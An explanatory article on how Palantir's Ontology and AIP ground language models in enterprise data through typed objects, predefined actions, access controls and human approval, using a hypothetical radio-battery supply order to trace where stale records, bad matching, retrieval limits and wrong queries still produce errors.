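# How Palantir's Ontology Constrains Language Models: Grounded Data, Permissioned Actions and Human Approval

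## What Palantir claims, and the terms needed to judge it

Palantir Technologies is a US software company that builds platforms for combining, analysing and displaying large amounts of data. Its customers come from intelligence, defence and commerce (Software Engineering Daily, 2024). Since 2023 it has also sold them software that connects their records and procedures to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

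Palantir says its software makes language models safe enough for operational decisions, where a wrong answer can misdirect supplies or, in military use, weapons. Its argument rests on the Ontology, a layer that represents an organisation's data as objects, properties and links, together with the logic and actions that apply to them. A model reads this layer instead of relying on its training data, and can change it only through operations the customer has defined.

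The Ontology is part of Foundry, Palantir's general data platform. According to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* (version of 2 July 2026), Foundry brings data from a customer's source systems into tables, cleans them, and then maps rows to objects, columns to properties and relationships to links. A language model wrote the summary and Palantir's engineers reviewed it. An object type defines one kind of thing, such as a depot, and its properties; a single depot is an object. An action type is a predefined set of changes to objects, with named parameters, rules and checks. Palantir's *The Ontology system* (copy of 2 September 2026) gives the military example of an ontology that joins the readiness of deployed forces to reconnaissance and target selection.

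Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to the Ontology. Customers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, or bring their own. Palantir's *AIP features* (copy of 26 August 2026) describes the tools for building with these models. The two most relevant here are AIP Logic, for fixed, multi-step functions in which some steps call a language model, and AIP Chatbot Studio, formerly Agent Studio, for conversational assistants.

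The Maven Smart System is Palantir's command-and-control software for armed forces, and Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* calls it the company's flagship. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in images from aircraft and satellites. The Defense Department signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for Maven in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). That same month, a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper,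 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Maven is best known for targeting, but the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer says it is also used for logistics, supply chains and force readiness (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

### How a language model answers a question

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the probability $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred runs. Developers train the model by running it on enormous quantities of text and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic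 graders prefer, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

No step in that loop looks anything up. When the training text repeats a fact many times, the probable continuation is usually true. This morning's stock at a particular depot is not in the training text, but the loop can still return a number because numbers tend to follow such questions. Training can make the model more likely to reply "I don't know", but it cannot supply the figure. A model's statement is usually called a hallucination if it is false or if the model's data do not support it.

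A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two halves of that definition. A brigade needs 200 radio batteries by Friday, and a supply officer asks an assistant built in AIP where to get them. Three depots stock these batteries.

| Depot | What the record shows | Batteries really free |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 260 on hand, 90 of them reserved | 170 |
| Birch | 240, counted nine days ago | 120 |
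| Cedar | 150 | 150 |

No single depot can fill the order. Alder and Cedar together can, with 320 free between them.

A model without access to the records could only guess at these figures. Grounding means supplying a model with retrieved data to base its answer on. Here, software fetches the three records and adds them to the model's input text, so the model can copy the figure 260. This makes unsupported statements less likely but doesn't rule them out. The model may still overlook the 90 reserved batteries and send the officer to Alder, or get a sum wrong. Better grounding would not help with Birch, because the false answer that Birch can fill the whole order follows from the record itself.

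In the simplest set-up the builder of the application decides in advance which records go into the model's input. The more flexible set-up uses tool calls. A tool is a function that a model may ask the software to run, such as a query or an action, and a call goes roughly like this:

1. The software adds a description of each available tool, with its parameters, to the model's input.
2. The model outputs a structured request, for instance a query for every depot that stocks this battery.
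3. The software recognises the request, checks it, runs the query and appends the result to the sequence.
4. The model continues from there, perhaps with another request.

Palantir relies on the fact that the model only produces text. Its *Core concepts*, a page of the AIP Logic documentation (copy of December 2025), says that models "can only ask to use tools" and that AIP Logic runs each call within the permissions of the user who started the function. A 2026 copy of Palantir's *Blocks* uses almost the same wording and lists four tools: one queries objects, one calls functions, one applies actions and one is a calculator. With the calculator, ordinary software works out that 260 minus 90 is 170, so the model doesn't have to predict the answer token by token.

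AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same split between requesting and running tools for its Amplify toolkit, which also calls each tool with the identity of the application's user. So if Palantir's design is safer than this common pattern, the reason must be the objects, action types, permissions and review behind the tools.

### The design claim in four parts

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, presented some of the ideas to a US Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, without naming AIP or the Ontology. His *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (Sankar, 2023) listed requirements for using military AI, including a way to structure data so that they reflect physical objects and their relationships, and a lasting audit trail. Later that month, a demonstration video of AIP made the claim widely known. It showed an operator planning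 an attack through a chatbot and included an assurance that clients decide what models "can and can't do on behalf of humans" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Palantir states its claims most fully in *Why create an Ontology?*, an undated page (copy of 5 September 2026) that divides every operational decision into data, logic, action and security. An older version, *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology* by the company's chief architect, Krishnaswamy, was in circulation by October 2024. It has only the first three parts, and mentions access controls without making them a separate part. It also describes decision-making as "AI-driven", where the newer page calls it "human-agent". Palantir's *Connecting Agents to Decisions*, a post from April 2026, already opens with the newer phrase.

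Both versions use the example of a fictional manufacturer of medical equipment (Titan Industries in the old text, Onyx Incorporated in the new) that runs short of material for surgical masks. The example shows how Palantir intends the software to work, but not how well it works. Palantir gives no error rates on the current page, and Krishnaswamy's text carries a notice that it "shall not create a warranty of any kind".

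The design breaks down into four claims, and evidence could support one while refuting another:

- The model reads the organisation's data through the Ontology.
- It changes things only through predefined actions.
- It works within access controls.
- A person approves what it proposes.

The three risks at issue are hallucination, error propagation and unauthorised action. Error propagation occurs when a mistake at one step carries into later steps and other people's records. Unauthorised action occurs when software changes or discloses something without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

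Palantir's answer to hallucination is to have the model read data through the Ontology. The company writes that AI use then "remains anchored in the reality of the enterprise". In AIP Logic, a builder selects the object types that a model can query and, if needed, the individual properties. The model receives nothing else unless the builder supplies it. For the battery order, it would get Alder's 260 and 90 as property values. But models in AIP can also read data that isn't stored as objects. Chatbots can draw on documents, and users can add files directly to a conversation in an application called AIP Threads. The claim therefore describes one way of building an application, and anyone testing it should first check what else was in the model's input. An object is also only as reliable as the record behind it, which is the problem with Birch.

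Restricting the model to predefined actions is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised action. Palantir writes that everything an agent or a human does depends on "precise authorization grants that explicitly dictate the set of allowable operations". In the battery case, the model could not write freely to the stock records. It could fill in the parameters of an action type for transferring stock, such as the depot and the quantity. The software would refuse the request if it failed the submission criteria, which are conditions on the user and the parameters. When a builder runs a finished AIP Logic function in the editor, the software displays the proposed edits without applying them. According to Palantir's *Getting started* (copy of 10 August 2026), the edits take effect only if an action or an automation calls the function.

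Predefined actions also help limit error propagation, since a wrong conclusion can enter the records only as a permitted change. They do less to limit how far that change spreads. Writeback sends a change made in the Ontology to an outside system of record. In the Onyx story, a single reallocation plan goes to a warehouse system, three business-management systems and a production planner, so a wrong plan would reach all five.

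A language model also seems able to change what the Ontology contains without using an action type. Pipeline Builder, Foundry's tool for preparing data, has a step that runs a language model over a table, and according to Palantir's summary of Foundry, pipelines feed object types directly. Palantir makes its claim about assistants and AIP Logic functions, so I would not extend it to every place where Foundry runs a model.

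Access controls also address unauthorised action, and they cover both reading and writing. Palantir's *AIP architecture* (copy of 12 February 2026) names three kinds. Role-based controls depend on a user's job, purpose-based controls depend on the reason for using the data, and markings are mandatory access labels that stay with data when the data are copied or transformed. Agents take their permissions either from a human user or from a project, the container in which a team keeps its work. Harper reported an official count of more than 100,000 personnel on Maven. If a model could read everything in the system, it would give them an easy way round every other restriction.

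Permissions don't make an answer correct, though. An officer with full access gets the same wrong figure for Birch as anyone else. Permissions can even make an answer worse. If the officer isn't allowed to see Cedar's records, the assistant will leave Cedar out, even though the system is working as designed.

Human approval is the only one of the four claims that bears on all three risks, because the reviewer has to catch whatever the rest of the design lets through. In the Onyx story, the agents can only stage a change such as a reallocation plan, meaning they prepare it and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Palantir presents this as a default that customers can switch off for processes they trust.

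Suppose the assistant proposes to move 200 batteries from Birch. It took the number from an object and filled in a predefined action for an officer authorized to order the transfer. Reading, acting and permissions have all worked as Palantir describes, but Birch has only 120 batteries. Unless the action type includes a rule about old counts, only the reviewer can stop the transfer before it leaves a brigade 80 batteries short on Friday. The reviewer will do so only if the screen shows the date of the count and he or she thinks nine days is too old.

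## How records become ontology objects, and which errors come with them

Birch's figure of 240 batteries was already wrong when the assistant read it. The number had passed from a shelf through a stock system and a series of tables, and people had made choices at each stage. A model receives only the resulting property value, without any record of those choices unless a builder has added one. Palantir calls the Ontology a "full-fidelity" representation of the enterprise, but it also concedes in its undated *Platform overview* that data rarely arrive in the clean and correct form that decision makers need.

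### From a source system to an object

Suppose a warehouse system holds Alder's count of 260 batteries and a separate system holds the reservations for 90 of them. Foundry first copies both into its own tables. This copying, which Palantir calls a sync, can run in batches, such as nightly, or as a continuous stream. *Palantir Foundry Design Patterns*, a guide on a practitioner's personal site, advises engineers to keep the first copy unmodified and to parse, clean, deduplicate and enrich the data in later steps. Foundry records which steps produced each table, so an engineer can trace a strange figure back to its source.

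A builder then creates the object type from the cleaned table. Palantir's *Create an object type* describes a set-up tool that turns every column into a property and lets the builder discard the ones nobody needs. The builder also picks a primary key, a property whose value differs for every object, such as a depot code. Links depend on these keys. If each reservation row contains a depot code, Foundry can link the reservation to that depot.

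According to Palantir's *Data restrictions*, a batch job fails if two rows in one update share a key or if a column's data type doesn't fit the property. With streamed data, the software drops the invalid record instead, so an object could miss an update with no failed job to reveal it. These checks cover only the form of the data, so an outdated whole number such as 240 still passes.

### What counts as a depot, and what counts as stock

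The best-practice section of Palantir's *Ontology design*, an undated guide, tells builders to define the concepts with "domain stakeholders" before they look at any source table. For depots, those would be supply officers and warehouse staff, who might decide that only permanent buildings count. An assistant that searches depots would then leave out a truck carrying 80 radio batteries for issue in the field. An officer looking for batteries would not learn about those 80, even though the answer covered every depot as defined.

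Stock is harder to define. Another part of Palantir's *Ontology design* warns against vague property names such as "value" and recommends specific ones such as "quantityOnHand". That name makes it fairly clear that Alder's 260 are the batteries on the shelf, but not that 90 of them are spoken for. The model needs the reservations as well. Palantir also tells builders to leave out columns that no user would want to see, search or filter by. This is sensible for a batch number, and harmful if a builder takes the reservations for clutter. (A model that has both figures can still pick the wrong one, which the next section takes up.)

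One remedy is a derived property, which the software computes on request. The structural part of Palantir's *Ontology design* recommends these over copied totals, because a copied total becomes wrong as soon as one update misses it. Alder's free stock would be the stock on hand minus the quantities on all linked reservations. With three reservations of 30 batteries each, 170 batteries would be free.

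Now suppose one of the three reservations carries a code that Alder stopped using last year. The reservation links to nothing, so the software subtracts only 60 and Alder appears to have 200 free batteries, exactly the brigade's order. But 30 of those batteries are reserved for someone else, even though the sum is correct for the data and the model reported it accurately.

If a pipeline generates keys by numbering the rows, a depot's key may change from one run to the next. Palantir warns that links can then disappear and that users can lose their edits, which the software attaches to the key.

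### One depot or two

The same depot often appears in several systems. Palantir advises builders to find an identifier that all the systems share, join the tables on it, and write precedence rules for conflicting values. In its example, the personnel system is authoritative for an employee's job title. Creating a separate object type for each source system instead leaves users to find the conflicts themselves.

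If the systems share no identifier, someone has to write a matching rule. A standard statistical method scores each pair of records field by field. Let $m$ be the probability that two records of the same depot agree on a field, and $u$ the probability that records of different depots do. Agreement adds $\log_2(m/u)$ to the score, and disagreement adds $\log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$, which is negative for any useful field. Suppose $m = 0.9$ and $u = 0.01$ for the name, and $m = 0.95$ and $u = 0.1$ for the town. Two records with the same name and different towns score $6.5 - 4.2 = 2.3$.

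Suppose a contractor's list contains two entries called Cedar. One is the army's depot, listed under the address of the contractor's office in another town. The other is an unrelated store in a third town, with 20 batteries. Both score 2.3 against the army's own record of Cedar, so no threshold can separate them:

- If the rule merges pairs that score above 5, it merges neither. Cedar's 150 batteries appear in two objects, and an assistant that adds them up will send the officer there for all 200.
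- If the rule merges pairs that score above 2, it merges both. Should the unrelated store's figure take precedence, Cedar will show 20 batteries. Alder and Cedar together then seem to have 190, ten too few, when they really have 320.

A careful model might detect two Cedar objects with identical figures, but if two different Cedars have been wrongly merged into one object, the model has no sign of the error. Another field, such as map coordinates, would probably distinguish the two, but somebody has to know that both exist before adding it.

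### How old Birch's count is

According to Palantir's *Funnel batch pipelines*, objects update whenever the tables behind them receive new data. *Funnel streaming pipelines* puts the delay for streams at seconds or minutes. But according to a reply in the Palantir community forum thread *Time required for synchronization of Ontology*, if a change to an object type breaks its pipeline, the objects receive no new data until a replacement pipeline has finished.

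A value's age includes the pipeline's delay and the time since someone last observed what the value describes. At Birch, that second part is nine days, so a faster pipeline would still deliver an old count.

How much a nine-day-old count can be trusted depends on the item. Birch had 240 batteries at the count and has 120 now. If they left at a steady rate, about 13 went each day, and Birch could have filled an order for 200 for the first three days after the count. A three-day limit on the age of counts would therefore have caught the error. For tents or spare axles, the same limit would reject good figures, so someone who knows the item has to set the limit.

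Foundry has ready-made freshness checks, but they would miss Birch. The main one in Palantir's *Types of checks* takes the time of a table's latest update, $t$, and subtracts the newest timestamp in a chosen column:

$$F = t - \max(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

If Alder and Cedar counted their stock this morning, the table's newest timestamp is a few hours old and the table passes the check, however old Birch's timestamp is. To catch an old count at Birch, the check would have to use the oldest timestamp. Another check measures the time since the table's last update, but an update resets that time even if it changes no data.

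Engineers can check the age of every row. A reply in the forum thread *Dataset Health Check for Freshness AND Content* suggests adding a column with the current time and comparing each row's timestamp with it. Palantir lets engineers set the run to abort if the check fails. Aborting would keep Birch's old count out, but it would also hold back the new counts from Alder and Cedar.

It seems better to load the old count with its date as a property, so that a reviewer, a model or a rule in an action type can take the date into account. A builder could easily drop that date, because Palantir's guide recommends keeping dates that matter to the business and excluding timestamps that only matter to data engineers, and a raw table can contain both under similar names. The same guide recommends a pipeline that sets an item's inventory status from quantity thresholds at each sync. At Birch, that pipeline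 would mark the batteries as sufficient every night, even though nobody had repeated the count.

### Corrections that outlast the facts

Suppose the supply officer phones Birch on Monday afternoon, learns that the correct figure is 120, and updates the object. The source system still holds 240, so the software needs a rule for which value to use. Palantir's *How user edits are applied*, in a version written before 30 June 2026, describes two settings. Under the default, a user's edit to a property overrides every later value from the source. Under the alternative, the edit applies only if it is newer than a timestamp that comes with the source row.

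The outcome under the second setting depends on what that timestamp records. Suppose the nightly sync delivers 240 again on Tuesday, and Birch restocks and counts 420 batteries the following week.

| Setting | Monday, after the edit | Tuesday | The following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit always wins (default) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Newer value wins, timestamp = time of the count | 120 | 120 | 420 |
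| Newer value wins, timestamp = time of the sync | 120 | 240 | 420 |

Only the middle row is correct throughout. With the default, the correction becomes the stale value and stays until someone edits the object again or changes the settings. With the sync time as the timestamp, the correction lasts one night. Sync times are a likely choice because Palantir suggests supplying the timestamp in the pipeline when a source system provides no update time.

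Empty fields can also override real data. If a user creates an object by hand and leaves some properties blank, Palantir's default setting keeps them blank even after the source system supplies values. Forum users discussed such a case in *Object edits conflict resolution strategy not working as expected*, where the object still showed nothing although the source had a value. A depot entered by hand before its records arrived could therefore appear to have no stock figure.

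### Model output among the records

The errors described so far come from people or ordinary software, but language models can add their own when a pipeline step runs one over a table. Palantir's *Use LLM node in Pipeline Builder* lists templates for classifying, summarising and translating text, scoring its sentiment, and extracting entities, which are specific pieces of information such as a product or a quantity.

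Suppose Birch's storekeeper sends a message saying that two pallets of radio batteries, 60 to a pallet, went to the field hospital. The pipeline uses a model to extract the item and quantity, the model returns "radio battery" and 2, and the next step subtracts 2 from 240. Birch now shows 238 batteries instead of 120. An assistant that reads this object and recommends Birch is properly grounded, but in data that contains another model's mistake. The object's count of 238 looks the same as one made by hand.

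Foundry can require the answer to fit a set format, and the step fails if it doesn't, but a wrong number in the right format still passes. Palantir also lets a builder try the prompt on sample rows and inspect the raw output. An evaluation suite, still in beta in the undated version of the page, compares outputs with expected answers. These checks test the prompt before or during deployment. The page describes no step in which a person approves each row.

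To save money, a builder can set the software to reuse the model's earlier outputs for rows whose prompt inputs haven't changed. The software still reruns the model on rows that returned an error or nothing, but a wrong answer in the correct format remains until the inputs change or someone clears the stored results.

Missing output is a simpler problem. In the forum thread *LLM translation failed during build*, a user reports that a translation step returned 70 to 90% of rows empty, and that repeated runs reduced the share but didn't bring it to zero. A reply suggests that a rate limit was the cause. In *LLM Node occasionally skipping lines during processing*, Jacob_SE describes rows that the model step missed at random. Two complaints can't establish how often the step fails, but they do show that a finished run can leave gaps.

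In its *Platform overview*, Palantir writes that the model step in a pipeline "sets the stage" for proposals that operators review and approve. The builder has to set up this review, for example by putting the extracted quantity in a separate property and adding an action with which the storekeeper accepts it. If the builder connects the model's output column directly to the stock figure, the pipeline will update the object without human review.

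Palantir also advises builders to store the source, a confidence score and a timestamp with any value a model generates. The source is probably the most useful to a reviewer, who can open the storekeeper's message and see the word "pallets". The confidence score may come from the same model that generated the value.

Models can now draft the definitions too. According to Palantir, an application builder called Pilot generates object types, properties, links and action types from a plain-language description. A separate interface gives outside AI coding tools more than 70 functions for building and changing such types, but not for writing the data in them. Pilot makes its changes on a branch, a working copy of the ontology, and Palantir's branch workflow includes review and approval before the changes take effect. A reviewer can ask whether "stock" should exclude reservations, but would not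 see from the definition alone that a particular reservation carries an old code.

### The labour of building and upkeep

People have to agree on the definitions, write the matching rules, choose the timestamps and set the age limits, then repeat much of this work when a source system changes. Palantir advertises training sessions in which customers get results with AI "in a matter of hours", which may well be true of a first application. Palantir's design guide gives no figures for the work of building or maintaining an ontology, and warns of deadlines, legacy systems and uneven skills. The company recommends a slightly imperfect ontology that is in use over a perfect one that is still being designed.

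Posts on the company's forum give some idea of the upkeep. One user requested a way to discard edits and return to the source data. To make corrections work properly, this user's team feeds edited values back into the pipeline and gives every row a new timestamp at each run. The software then has to reindex the whole object type, which costs money each time. The user calls the requirement "very annoying". People post when something has gone wrong, so such threads can help identify the chores but not how many hours a typical customer spends on them.

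Another forum post, *Ontology and Pipeline Design Principles*, says that no ontology is perfect and that a good one delivers value. That standard is reasonable for a sales dashboard but weaker for an assistant that proposes actions, because an ontology can deliver value on most days and still lead to a brigade being sent to Birch by mistake.

### Who gets to define the categories

Scholars of data infrastructure criticise the categories themselves as well as inaccurate data. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined the international classification of diseases, race classification under apartheid and a scheme for recording nurses' work. They argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, and that people stop noticing the choice once it is part of the systems they work with. Hospitals, for example, could easily overlook nursing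 work that had no category. The truck with 80 batteries is a mild case of the same problem. A more serious case would be an object type that sorts vehicles into military and civilian with no value for "unknown", because everyone who uses the data would be limited to those two options.

Palantir's design guide doesn't discuss this literature, but it does address who should take part. It recommends that a working group from several departments define shared object types, and that the people who will use the names review them. If supply officers, warehouse staff and drivers all take part, one of them will probably mention the truck. The guide also recommends describing each element and its valid values in writing, and having people and agents try to answer real questions with the finished ontology.

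The guide also makes early choices hard to reverse. Once an object type is in production, Palantir wants its core structure to stay stable, with new teams adding linked types around it, because a change to a core type can break every application that depends on it. Palantir also counts naming and clarity of meaning among the things that are hard to fix later. The people involved at the start therefore have more influence than those who join afterwards. Everyone Palantir names for this early work is a builder, a stakeholder or a user of the software, which leaves out people the data describes, such as a driver whose truck a pipeline has classed as military.

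## How a model reads the ontology, and what that does to hallucination

Even if someone has corrected Birch's record to 120 batteries and every other record is accurate, the supply officer can still get a wrong answer if the right records don't reach the model or the model misreads them. Palantir calls its approach ontology-augmented generation, or grounding a model in Ontology data, logic and actions. The term is a variation on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the common technique of searching a collection of texts and adding the best matches to a model's input.

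Palantir's *Ontology-augmented generation* (copy of 31 July 2026), a guide for builders, is mostly about searching documents. Palantir writes that finding the relevant context is often the hardest part of the design. If an application can't answer a question that its documents cover, builders should check retrieval first, because that is often the step that fails. This emphasis is somewhat inconsistent with the company's broader argument, in which the model queries exact, typed records. AIP supports both methods, and the likely errors depend on which one the builder uses.

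### Four routes from the Ontology to the model

**Retrieval context** is information that the software fetches and adds to the model's input with every new user message. Palantir's *Retrieval context* describes this step as deterministic, so it runs regardless of what the model outputs. The builder supplies either a fixed set of objects or the few objects that best match the message. Palantir's 2026 guide to building a first chatbot recommends retrieval context for most uses and reserves tools for complex chatbots and those that take actions. In AIP Logic, the builder can similarly place chosen properties of an object directly into the prompt.

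With three depots, a fixed set works well because the software inserts all three records and the model can't skip the lookup. With 40 depots, best-match selection is a poor choice because it returns only five objects by default, according to a reply in the community forum thread *AIP Agent Studio*. It ranks objects by how closely their text resembles the question, and a depot with 12 radio batteries resembles a question about them about as closely as one with 260. An officer who asked for the total stock could get the sum of only five depots.

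**The object query tool** lets the model write a structured query. According to Palantir's *Tools* (copy of 6 September 2026), it can filter objects, aggregate them, inspect them and follow their links. In the notation that users show on the forum, a query for the battery order might look like this:

```
FILTER item == 'radio battery'
FILTER freeStock >= 200
ORDER BY freeStock DESC
```

The selection is exact, so a depot with 199 free batteries fails the filter however well its description matches the question. The model could also follow links from Alder to its reservations, and an aggregation would add up their quantities.

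**Functions** move more of the work into code. A developer could write one that takes an item and a quantity, subtracts reserved stock and returns the smallest combination of depots that can fill the order. The model would only supply the two inputs and report the result. But some functions, such as those built in AIP Logic, can call a language model. A chatbot also uses the latest version of a function unless the builder selects a specific one, so its answers can change even if nobody has edited the chatbot.

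**Semantic search over text** is for material such as storekeepers' messages or the regulation on who may draw on reserved stock. Builders cut the documents into chunks and store each chunk as an object. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the question and returns the nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

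$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. Palantir says builders can set up such a search through a chatbot without code, or write it as a function for more control.

A question often doesn't resemble the passage that answers it. One remedy in Palantir's guide is to have a model write a hypothetical answer and search for chunks similar to it. General-purpose embedding models also place specialist terms close together, so chunks about different subjects get similar embeddings. Keyword search distinguishes such terms better, but a search for "deer collisions" would miss a rule about animal collisions.

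Palantir therefore suggests running both searches and merging the two lists with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. Each chunk $d$ receives the score

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is its position in list $i$ and $k$ is a constant, 60 in Palantir's sample code. A chunk that tops the keyword list but is missing from the other scores $1/61 \approx 0.016$. A chunk in tenth place on both lists scores $2/70 \approx 0.029$ and wins. The method rewards agreement between the searches and ignores how good each match was. If only the keyword search finds the regulation on reserved stock, a dozen chatty messages about batteries could push it out of the model's input.

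A reply in the forum thread *Replicating a RAG CoPilot for use with Customer Service Engine* describes nearest-chunk search as "sometimes sufficient, but usually not". Palantir's guide suggests skipping search if all the material fits into the model's input. Its example is still GPT-4o, whose limit of 128,000 tokens corresponds to more than 300 pages.

### Five errors, and which ones structured queries reduce

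People use the word hallucination for several faults that need different remedies. The battery order can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Battery example | What a structured query changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The answer names a depot called Elm, which doesn't exist | Much less likely, provided the model runs a query |
| Wrong query | The query filters on stock on hand when the officer needs free stock | Malformed queries fail, but a valid query for the wrong thing runs |
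| Missed record | Cedar's record never reaches the model | Less likely than with best-match search, unless a limit cuts the list |
| Misread result | The model gets 170 and 150 and gives the sum as 310 | Less likely if the software does the arithmetic |
| Unsupported inference | The answer promises that Alder will restock on Thursday, and no record mentions a delivery | Nothing |

Structured queries help most against invented facts because the names and numbers come from stored objects, but only if the model runs the query. A chatbot can respond from its model and instructions alone, and if it has only tools attached, the model decides whether to call them. Users can check the steps behind a response to see whether a query ran.

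Some wrong queries are easy to notice. In the forum thread *Prompt*, the software rejected an incorrectly formatted object query and sent the model a correction so it could try again. A reply explains that models don't always format tool calls the same way. In *Error in Ontology SQL Tool during AIP Logic LLM Calls*, a user got an obscure syntax error from a query that the model had written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Important improvements needed to automated Prompt Instructions*, a user reports "far fewer mistakes" after adding rules to the prompt, such as using only one object type per query, but gives no counts. These failures waste time, but a well-formed query for the wrong quantity is more dangerous because it produces no error message.

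Missed records are harder to notice because a list of correct records doesn't show that others are absent. In *Object Query used by AIP Agent is limited to 6 results*, a user reports always getting six objects, although the query allowed 100 and about 20 matched. Someone who replied could not reproduce the problem. In *Ontology Object Type + Link as context in AIP Logic*, another user found that a query pulled in every row, and that a row limit didn't help because the rows had no defined order. A limit of five on an unsorted list of 40 depots would give the model five arbitrary depots. A builder can avoid this by sorting the list before cutting it, or by having the software return the total count with the results.

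A model is more likely to misread a result when it has more data to go through, so it is safer for it to report one number that software has computed than to count thousands of rows itself. In *AIP Logic function hits rate limit for 4000 ontology objects*, a forum user describes storing 20 years of daily share prices as about 4,000 objects per share and asking how often a share had gained more than 5% in the past ten years. The calculator tool worked through the objects one by one until it hit a usage limit. The user got the answer from an outside tool that treats the rows as a single table.

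A query cannot prevent a model from drawing an unsupported inference from the data it returns. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), which tests Pillai's own system for querying company data, puts this error in a separate category. Its example is an answer that blames a drop in revenue on staffing without any evidence, though the revenue figure itself may be correct. Similarly, stock records show how many batteries a depot holds, but usually not why it holds that many or what will arrive next week.

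### How true data send the officer to Alder

With Birch corrected, the three depots look like this:

| Depot | On hand | Reserved | Free | On hand ≥ 200 | Free ≥ 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 260 | 90 | 170 | yes | no |
| Birch | 120 | 0 | 120 | no | no |
| Cedar | 150 | 0 | 150 | no | no |

The officer types, "Which depot has 200 radio batteries?" The model writes a query that filters on stock on hand, and the software returns Alder. The model answers, "Alder has 260 radio batteries and can fill your order." The count is correct, but the claim that Alder can fill the order is false, because 90 of the batteries are reserved for another unit. Either the brigade receives 170 and is 30 short on Friday, or the depot gives it 30 that were reserved for the other unit.

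Every simple check would miss the mistake, because the object and property exist, the query ran without error, and 260 matches the stock system. A link to the source would take the officer to a genuine record showing the same number. Only someone who looked at the filter and knew about reservations would find the error.

The right filter returns no depots. That empty result is useful if the model then runs a second query, which sorts the depots by free stock and shows that Alder and Cedar have 320 between them. The model could also stop after the first query and report to the officer that nobody can supply the batteries, which would be another wrong answer from a correct query.

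Builders can make the mistake less likely in several ways. They can give the depot a derived property for free stock and leave stock on hand out of the query tool, although the assistant then can't tell anyone how much is physically there. They can provide a function that does the whole calculation. AIP Chatbot Studio also has a tool that lets the chatbot pause and ask the user a question, such as whether reserved batteries count, but the model has to detect the ambiguity first.

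Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) found this kind of mistake in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, which tested models on a retail database with a table of daily inventory counts. The models often added up the stock on hand across all the days, which produced totals about a thousand times too high. A written rule to use only the latest count for each product and store fixed this on nearly every question. A supply officer would notice that a figure of 260,000 batteries is wrong, but an incorrect figure of 260 would look plausible.

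### Tests on company databases

The closest evidence on structured grounding comes from tests in which a model answers questions about a company database. The model writes SQL from the names of the tables and columns, either with or without a semantic layer. The 2026 survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* defines a semantic layer as a formal mapping from business concepts to the underlying tables that also restricts how a query may join and filter those tables. Palantir's Ontology does much the same with object types, links and derived properties.

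A 2023 benchmark made the idea popular. Juan Sequeda and colleagues, then at the data company data.world, asked GPT-4 questions about an insurance database with 199 tables. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, it got 16.7% right by writing SQL and 54.2% right by querying an ontology of the same data. In a 2024 follow-up, Allemang and Sequeda added software that checked each query against the ontology's rules, which raised accuracy to about 72%. The model no longer invented types or properties, and the remaining errors were wrong queries that followed the wrong path through existing properties.

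GPT-4's scores are long out of date. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 questions from the insurance benchmark, 20 times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. The overall scores imply that the layer covered eight of the questions; the other three required joins it couldn't express.

| Questions | SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | Semantic layer, either model |
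|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the layer | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Not covered | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% |

The layer scored zero on questions outside its scope because it returned error messages, which are less alarming than the plausible but wrong numbers that faulty SQL typically produced. A supply officer who sees an error message can phone the depots instead. The result also shows a drawback of structure, since one of the models answered all the uncovered questions correctly when it was free to write its own SQL. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) attributes the zero to missing modelling, and the score was also zero in 2023.

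Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model extend the layer to cover all 11 questions. The scores rose to 98.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 90.0% and 84.1% when the models wrote SQL on the same tidier tables. They knew the test questions when they built the extension, so these figures show how well a layer works when someone has anticipated the question, which won't always happen in a real operation.

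They also write that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data", but by their own explanation this depends on the model picking the right metric and dimensions. If the layer defines both "stock on hand" and "free stock", and the model picks "stock on hand" for a question about free stock, the layer will return 260 for Alder every time.

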